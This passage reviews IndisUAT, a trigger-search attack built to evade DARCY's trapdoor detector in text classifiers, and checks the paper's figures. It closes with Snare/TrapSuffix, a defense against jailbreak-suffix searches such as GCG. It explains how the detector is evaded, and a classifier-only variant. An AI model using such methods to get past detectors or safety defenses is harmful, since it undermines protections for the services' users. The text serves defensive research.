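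Le and colleagues showed that several trapdoors per class protect well against the original search, and against versions of it that skip candidates or avoid a surrogate trained on ten earlier triggers. Many defenses could not claim as much. Le and colleagues state that their work covers only attacks of this type, but *Obfuscated Gradients* holds that a strong defense must also withstand future attacks within its threat model, and Tramèr and colleagues had found that defenders' own adaptive tests are typically incomplete.

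The main gap in these tests is that no attacker looked for a trigger that makes the classifier's last-layer output resemble its output on clean texts, as He and colleagues' attack on image trapdoors does. Such an attacker would not need to know where the trapdoors are, because it could compute what clean output looks like from the classifier's weights and a collection of ordinary texts. The adaptive attackers that were tested did not have the real detector, so they could only steer away from triggers they had already found and could still run into trapdoors they had not found.

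## IndisUAT: a trigger search that imitates clean text inside the detector

In September 2024, Peng and colleagues published IndisUAT, short for "indistinguishable universal adversarial triggers". It searches for trigger words that make the classifier err while DARCY's detector responds as it would to clean text. The idea comes from He and colleagues' attack on image trapdoors, which matched an attacked image's activations to those of clean images.

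### A condition added to the search

In a classifier protected by DARCY, the original trigger search tends to end at the planted words. IndisUAT adds a condition that these words should fail. Write *d*(*x*) for the detector's response to a text *x*, as a list of numbers. The search goes as follows:

1. Pick a class at random, run the detector on clean texts from it, and average the responses. Call the average *d̄*.
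2. For each position in the trigger, which is three words long by default, use the gradient method from *HotFlip* to list promising replacement words.
3. Add each candidate trigger to the texts under attack and compute the cosine similarity between the detector's responses and *d̄*.
4. Discard every candidate whose similarity is below a threshold *τ*, which is 0.8 in the main experiments.
5. Of the candidates that remain, keep the one that most raises the classifier's loss on the correct labels, and repeat.

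In symbols, the attacker looks for the trigger *S* that solves

maximize Σ L(*f*(*S* + *x*), *y*) subject to cos(*d*(*S* + *x*), *d̄*) ≥ *τ*

The objective in the paper, however, minimizes the same similarity that the condition keeps at 0.8 or above, so the search would tend toward triggers that only just pass. Elsewhere Peng and colleagues say they want a response very similar to the one on clean text, so the minimization is probably a mistake.

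Suppose the detector returns two probabilities, one for "clean" and one for "trigger", and its average response to clean text is (1, 0). The table applies the condition to the three invented triggers from the earlier adaptive-attacker example, in which the defender had planted "queen" and "rook".

| Trigger | Classifier loss for the target class | Detector's response | Similarity to clean text | Passes at 0.8 |
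|---|---|---|---|---|
| king gambit | 0.10 | (0.03, 0.97) | 0.03 | no |
| rook endgame | 0.20 | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.05 | no |
| velvet lamp | 0.60 | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.99 | yes |

The first two triggers fool the classifier more thoroughly, but the search discards them and keeps "velvet lamp".

With two probabilities, a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a "clean" probability of 4/7, or about 57%, so a trigger can pass with a probability only slightly above one half. Peng and colleagues recommend a threshold close to 1 when the classifier contains more than ten trapdoors, because these make the detector much more sensitive. A threshold of 0.99 would require a "clean" probability of about 88%.

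A fixed condition is also easier to set than a weighted penalty. In his first attack on image trapdoors, Carlini had to use trial and error to decide how heavily to penalize similarity to the signature. The IndisUAT attacker can choose the threshold from the detector's behavior on clean text and then focus on fooling the classifier.

### Results against five trapdoors

Peng and colleagues tested IndisUAT on the same four datasets that Le and colleagues had used, with five trapdoors per class, and averaged the results of at least five runs. For both the attack and DARCY, they used a much larger vocabulary of 330,000 words. About 126,000 came from the datasets, and they generated the rest at random. Their version of DARCY may therefore have used trapdoor words that appear in no genuine text. Such words might make cleaner trapdoors, but they might also be far from the words that a trigger search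 tends to select.

The attack worked best on the convolutional network. On Movie Reviews, the detector caught 99.5% of the triggers from the original search but only 1.7% of those from IndisUAT. The classifier's accuracy under IndisUAT was 0.7%, so it must have mislabeled at least 97.6% of the attacked reviews without the detector catching them.

The original search did about as much damage to a convolutional network without trapdoors in Le and colleagues' tests. The planted words evidently left the classifier's other weaknesses in place, and avoiding those words barely reduced the damage an attacker could do.

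The next table gives DARCY's TPR and FPR (%) on the Sentiment Treebank (SST) and AG News (AG), first against the original search and then against IndisUAT. The last column is the classifier's accuracy (%) under IndisUAT.

| Dataset | Classifier | TPR, original | TPR, IndisUAT | FPR, original | FPR, IndisUAT | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | RNN | 94.3 | 53.5 | 29.0 | 50.9 | 36.9 |
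| SST | CNN | 100.0 | 8.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| SST | BERT | 89.4 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| AG | RNN | 100.0 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 11.6 | 52.6 |
| AG | CNN | 100.0 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 33.2 |
| AG | BERT | 91.1 | 32.4 | 27.5 | 13.1 | 62.7 |

The clearest case is the convolutional network on AG News, where the TPR fell from 100% to 6.4% between the two attacks while the FPR hardly changed. The detector then flagged attacked texts slightly less often than clean ones, as the search was designed to achieve.

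With the recurrent network and BERT, the detector mostly performed close to chance. On the Sentiment Treebank with the recurrent network, it flagged about half the texts, whether or not they contained a trigger. It did a little better on AG News, where with either classifier it flagged attacked texts about two and a half times as often as clean ones.

Peng and colleagues conclude that DARCY is most vulnerable when it protects a convolutional network. Le and colleagues had also found this network the most vulnerable of the three when an attacker skipped up to 30 candidates. This may be because a convolutional network responds to short patterns of words and keeps only the strongest responses. If a trigger avoids the patterns of the planted words, the last layer may contain no trace of them, whereas a recurrent network carries some effect of every word through to the end. Neither group tested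 this explanation.

### False positive rates that should not move

The reported FPR varies with the attack, although it should not, because it concerns only clean texts. For BERT on AG News, it was 27.5% in the test with the original search, 13.1% with IndisUAT and 100% with three other attacks. The detectors, thresholds or clean texts must have differed between tests.

This exaggerates some of the falls in TPR. For the recurrent network on AG News, the TPR fell by 71 points, but the FPR also fell, by 30 points. The detector had become less likely to flag text in general, so the attack cannot have caused the whole fall in TPR.

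The detection AUC does not solve the problem. Each value that can be checked on these two datasets equals the average of the TPR and the share of clean texts that passed, so Peng and colleagues seem to have computed the AUC at a single threshold, as Le and colleagues apparently did for most of theirs. An AUC computed this way can be near 50% for opposite reasons. On the Sentiment Treebank, it was 52.4% for the convolutional network, whose detector let almost everything through, and 50.0% for BERT, whose detector rejected everything.

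In the BERT test on the Sentiment Treebank, the detector flagged every text, clean or attacked, so the result does not show that IndisUAT evaded it. A detector that flags all clean text is useless even without an attack. When the attack was TextBugger, an older method that swaps words in individual texts, the detector flagged 99% of clean texts and 99% of attacked texts. The 1.6% in the row for the original search looks out of place beside these figures and may not be a new measurement.

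### Summary claims and the numbers behind them

According to the abstract, IndisUAT lowers the TPR by at least 40.8 points for the recurrent network and 90.6 for the convolutional network. The claim is correct, but the 40.8-point drop was measured on the Sentiment Treebank, where the detector was flagging half of all clean texts and would have been of no practical use even if the TPR had not fallen.

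Peng and colleagues' claims about BERT don't match the table. They write that its TPR fell by at least 27.4 points on every dataset, but on the Sentiment Treebank it rose from 89.4% to 100%. They also write that its accuracy fell by at least 27.3 points, but on AG News it fell by 25.3 points, from 88.0% to 62.7%.

They also state that, for the recurrent and convolutional networks, IndisUAT lowered accuracy more than the other attacks did. On AG News, this is true for TextBugger and two similar methods, TextFooler and PWWS, which could change up to three words per text, but not for the original trigger search. The table shows accuracy (%) on AG News.

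| Attack | RNN | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| Original trigger search | 8.7 | 0.0 | 53.3 |
| TextFooler | 79.2 | 73.3 | 24.7 |
| PWWS | 81.1 | 76.1 | 25.1 |
| TextBugger | 80.4 | 75.3 | 25.0 |
| IndisUAT | 52.6 | 33.2 | 62.7 |

As expected, the original search did more damage to all three classifiers, because it can use the planted words and their neighbours, while IndisUAT has to avoid them. The condition greatly weakened the attack on AG News but not on Movie Reviews.

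An attacker, however, needs texts to get the wrong label and also pass the detector. With the convolutional network on AG News, the original search changed every label, but the detector caught every text. With IndisUAT, the classifier mislabelled 66.8% of texts and the detector flagged only 6.4%, so at least 60% were mislabelled and passed the detector. The classifier would have mislabelled some of these anyway, since it got 15% of clean texts wrong.

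The range is wider for BERT on AG News. The detector missed 8.9% of the texts from the original search, so at most 8.9% could have both evaded detection and received a wrong label. For IndisUAT, that share is between 5% and 37%, or about 25% if wrong labels and detection were independent. IndisUAT was probably the more useful attack here too, although it changed fewer labels.

Even the damage to BERT is uncertain, because the paper's comparison with adversarial training gives 32.9% instead of 62.7%. The convolutional network's figure also differs there (26.2% instead of 33.2%), while the recurrent network's is the same. If one set of figures came from classifiers with trapdoors and the other from classifiers without them, that would explain the two differences but not the exact match for the recurrent network. IndisUAT did more damage to BERT than the original search if 32.9% is right, but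 less if 62.7% is right. The original search did more damage to the other two classifiers whichever figures are right.

### What the attacker needs

In their discussion of limitations, Peng and colleagues write that IndisUAT requires neither gradients nor access to the target model "at the inference stage". This is true of every universal trigger once an attacker has found it. But the search for the trigger uses the classifier's gradients to list candidates, and it needs the detector's response to each candidate to decide which to keep.

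This is an oracle attacker in Le and colleagues' classification, and they had already acknowledged that detection falls significantly against such attackers. IndisUAT shows how far it can fall, but it does not contradict their results against attackers who must train a surrogate detector.

Peng and colleagues' black-box results concern other tasks. The word "aunts" lowered one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 0.5%, and another's from 90.4% to 1.5%, even though the search had not used the second model. Other triggers, found on a small version of GPT-2, made a larger version produce racist text. These results confirm Wallace and colleagues' finding that triggers transfer between models, but they do not show that a trigger would evade a detector the attacker had never seen. According to Peng and colleagues, transfer to other defended models depends on having full information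 about the detector.

An attacker could try to get the detector's responses from a live system, but this would take many queries. A single pass that tests 20 candidates for each of three positions on 100 texts requires 6,000 responses, and the search makes several passes. A system that only accepts or rejects texts would also not reveal the numbers needed for the cosine similarity. The attacker could use the share of rejected texts as a rough substitute, but this would give less guidance when the detector rejected nearly every candidate. A defender could therefore make the attack considerably harder by returning only a yes or no and limiting the number of queries, at least until the detector leaked.

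An attacker who has the classifier's weights may not need the detector. They could imitate clean text in the classifier's last layer by keeping only the triggers that bring that layer's output close to its average for clean texts from the target class. The published figures are for the version that consults the detector, so it is unknown whether this variant would defeat DARCY. If it did, it would be a far more serious threat than an attack that uses the detector as an oracle, because the attacker would need only the classifier.

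### Why the defender cannot keep adding trapdoors

Le and colleagues had recommended adding more trapdoors to counter stronger attackers, and claimed that 30 per class would guarantee a robust defense. Peng and colleagues tested larger numbers and found that the classifier's accuracy fell sharply. With 50 trapdoors, the convolutional network's accuracy fell by 34.64%. If that figure is in percentage points, like their other figures of this kind, a classifier with 85% accuracy would drop to about 50%.

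The way DARCY plants its words probably explains much of the loss. Peng and colleagues report that texts in the four datasets average 19 to 35 words, so if every altered copy begins with 50 trapdoor words, those words make up more than half of it. The classifier must also learn to associate 50 words with each class regardless of the rest of the text, and some of those words will occur in genuine texts. Putting only a few of the words in each copy might reduce the damage, but the classifier might then learn each trapdoor less well.

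Peng and colleagues say that a less accurate classifier also weakens the detector, because a last layer that no longer separates the classes properly is less likely to separate clean texts from attacked ones. They conclude that DARCY cannot stop IndisUAT by adding trapdoors without limit.

A defender might still find a reasonable compromise between 5 and 50 trapdoors. With 20, IndisUAT lowered BERT's accuracy by 38.2 points on Movie Reviews and 37.8 on Subjectivity, and the TPR by 53.1 and 31.9 points. If the TPR fell from the rates Peng and colleagues measured with five trapdoors, 91.7% and 85.0%, the detector still caught about 39% of attacks on Movie Reviews and 53% on Subjectivity. This is too little to protect a service, but well above the 1.7% for the convolutional network with five trapdoors. Peng and colleagues report that the number of trapdoors affected BERT less than the other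 two classifiers, and that the TPR stayed significantly below its baseline in every case they tried.

Le and colleagues' claim about 30 trapdoors concerns an attacker who skips high-ranking words and trains a surrogate, whereas IndisUAT uses the real detector, so these results do not directly refute it. But a defender who follows the recommendation loses some accuracy, and gets much less protection if the detector leaks.

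### How well the triggers hide

Peng and colleagues also claim that their triggers are hard to notice. They used the Universal Sentence Encoder to compare each text with and without the trigger. On AG News and Subjectivity, the average similarity was between 0.85 and 0.93 with their triggers, and between 0.74 and 0.83 with DARCY's trapdoor words.

High similarity is unsurprising when an attacker adds only three words to a text of more than 20. If the texts with trapdoors contained all five words for a class, as DARCY's training copies do, they would differ more from the originals simply because they have more added words.

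One published example puts the trigger "wolken mitzi cops" at the end of a sentence from a film's plot summary. The similarity is 0.94, but no reader would take these words for part of the sentence, and a filter that checks for rare or improbable words might well catch them. IndisUAT does not reward fluency, so a defender could combine DARCY with a filter such as ONION, and the attacker would have to find words that get past both. The attacker could add fluency to the search as a second condition, but each condition leaves fewer triggers to choose from.

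The other example adds "crap generic depiction" to the end of a factual sentence about a film by Steven Soderbergh. The sentence resembles those in the Subjectivity dataset, where the classifier decides whether a text states a fact or expresses an opinion. If it comes from that dataset, the text now includes an opinion, and a classifier that changes its answer may be right. Some of the lost accuracy on that dataset may therefore not reflect errors, just as with the sentiment words that Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed in their triggers.

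Both examples have the trigger at the end of the text, where the USE detector would miss it.

### How far to trust the result

DARCY was peer reviewed for the 2021 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. IndisUAT was released as a preprint, and as of October 2026 no peer-reviewed version, independent replication or reply from DARCY's creators seems to have appeared. Carlini's attack on image trapdoors had much firmer support because that defense's creators accepted the result.

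Replication should be feasible because Le and colleagues released the code for DARCY, Peng and colleagues say they released theirs, and the classifiers are small enough for a single graphics card. The most useful test would use the same detector, threshold and clean texts for both attacks, so that any change in the TPR came from the triggers alone. It would also report the share of texts that both receive a wrong label and escape detection, and include the variant that uses only the classifier's last layer.

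Until then, the general finding that an attacker with DARCY's detector can find triggers it does not recognise deserves more confidence than most of the individual figures. Le and colleagues had already observed this, and the attacks on image trapdoors would suggest it too. The results for the convolutional network are also too large for a shift in the threshold to explain. The figures for the recurrent network and BERT are less reliable, and the worst-looking result for DARCY, BERT on the Sentiment Treebank, provides almost no information about the attack.

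### Trap suffixes in language models

Defenders have since planted weaknesses in large language models too, where attackers search for a suffix that makes the model answer harmful requests. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense, first called TrapSuffix, that fine-tunes a small set of added weights around 100 rare tokens. Training steers the attacker's search toward these tokens and teaches the model to respond to them with harmless answers that do not sound like refusals, so that some attacks stop too early. If an attack succeeds anyway, the defender checks the prompt for the planted tokens. Across five attacks on three models, the success rate fell from 53% to 1%, but this counts only successes without a planted token. In all, 124 attempts succeeded, or about 8%, and the defender could trace 109 of them. Of the traced successes, 91 came from one attack; for the other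 four attacks, the defender traced only 18 of 33. Du and colleagues also tested attackers who knew between 20% and 100% of the planted tokens and avoided them, and gave those who knew them all up to 4,000 search steps instead of the usual 500. None succeeded, but the tests used one model, 25 harmful requests and a single attack, GCG, which had succeeded on only 16% of such a set, or four requests, without the defense. They did not repeat these tests with their strongest attack on that model, which had succeeded 94% of the time without the defense.
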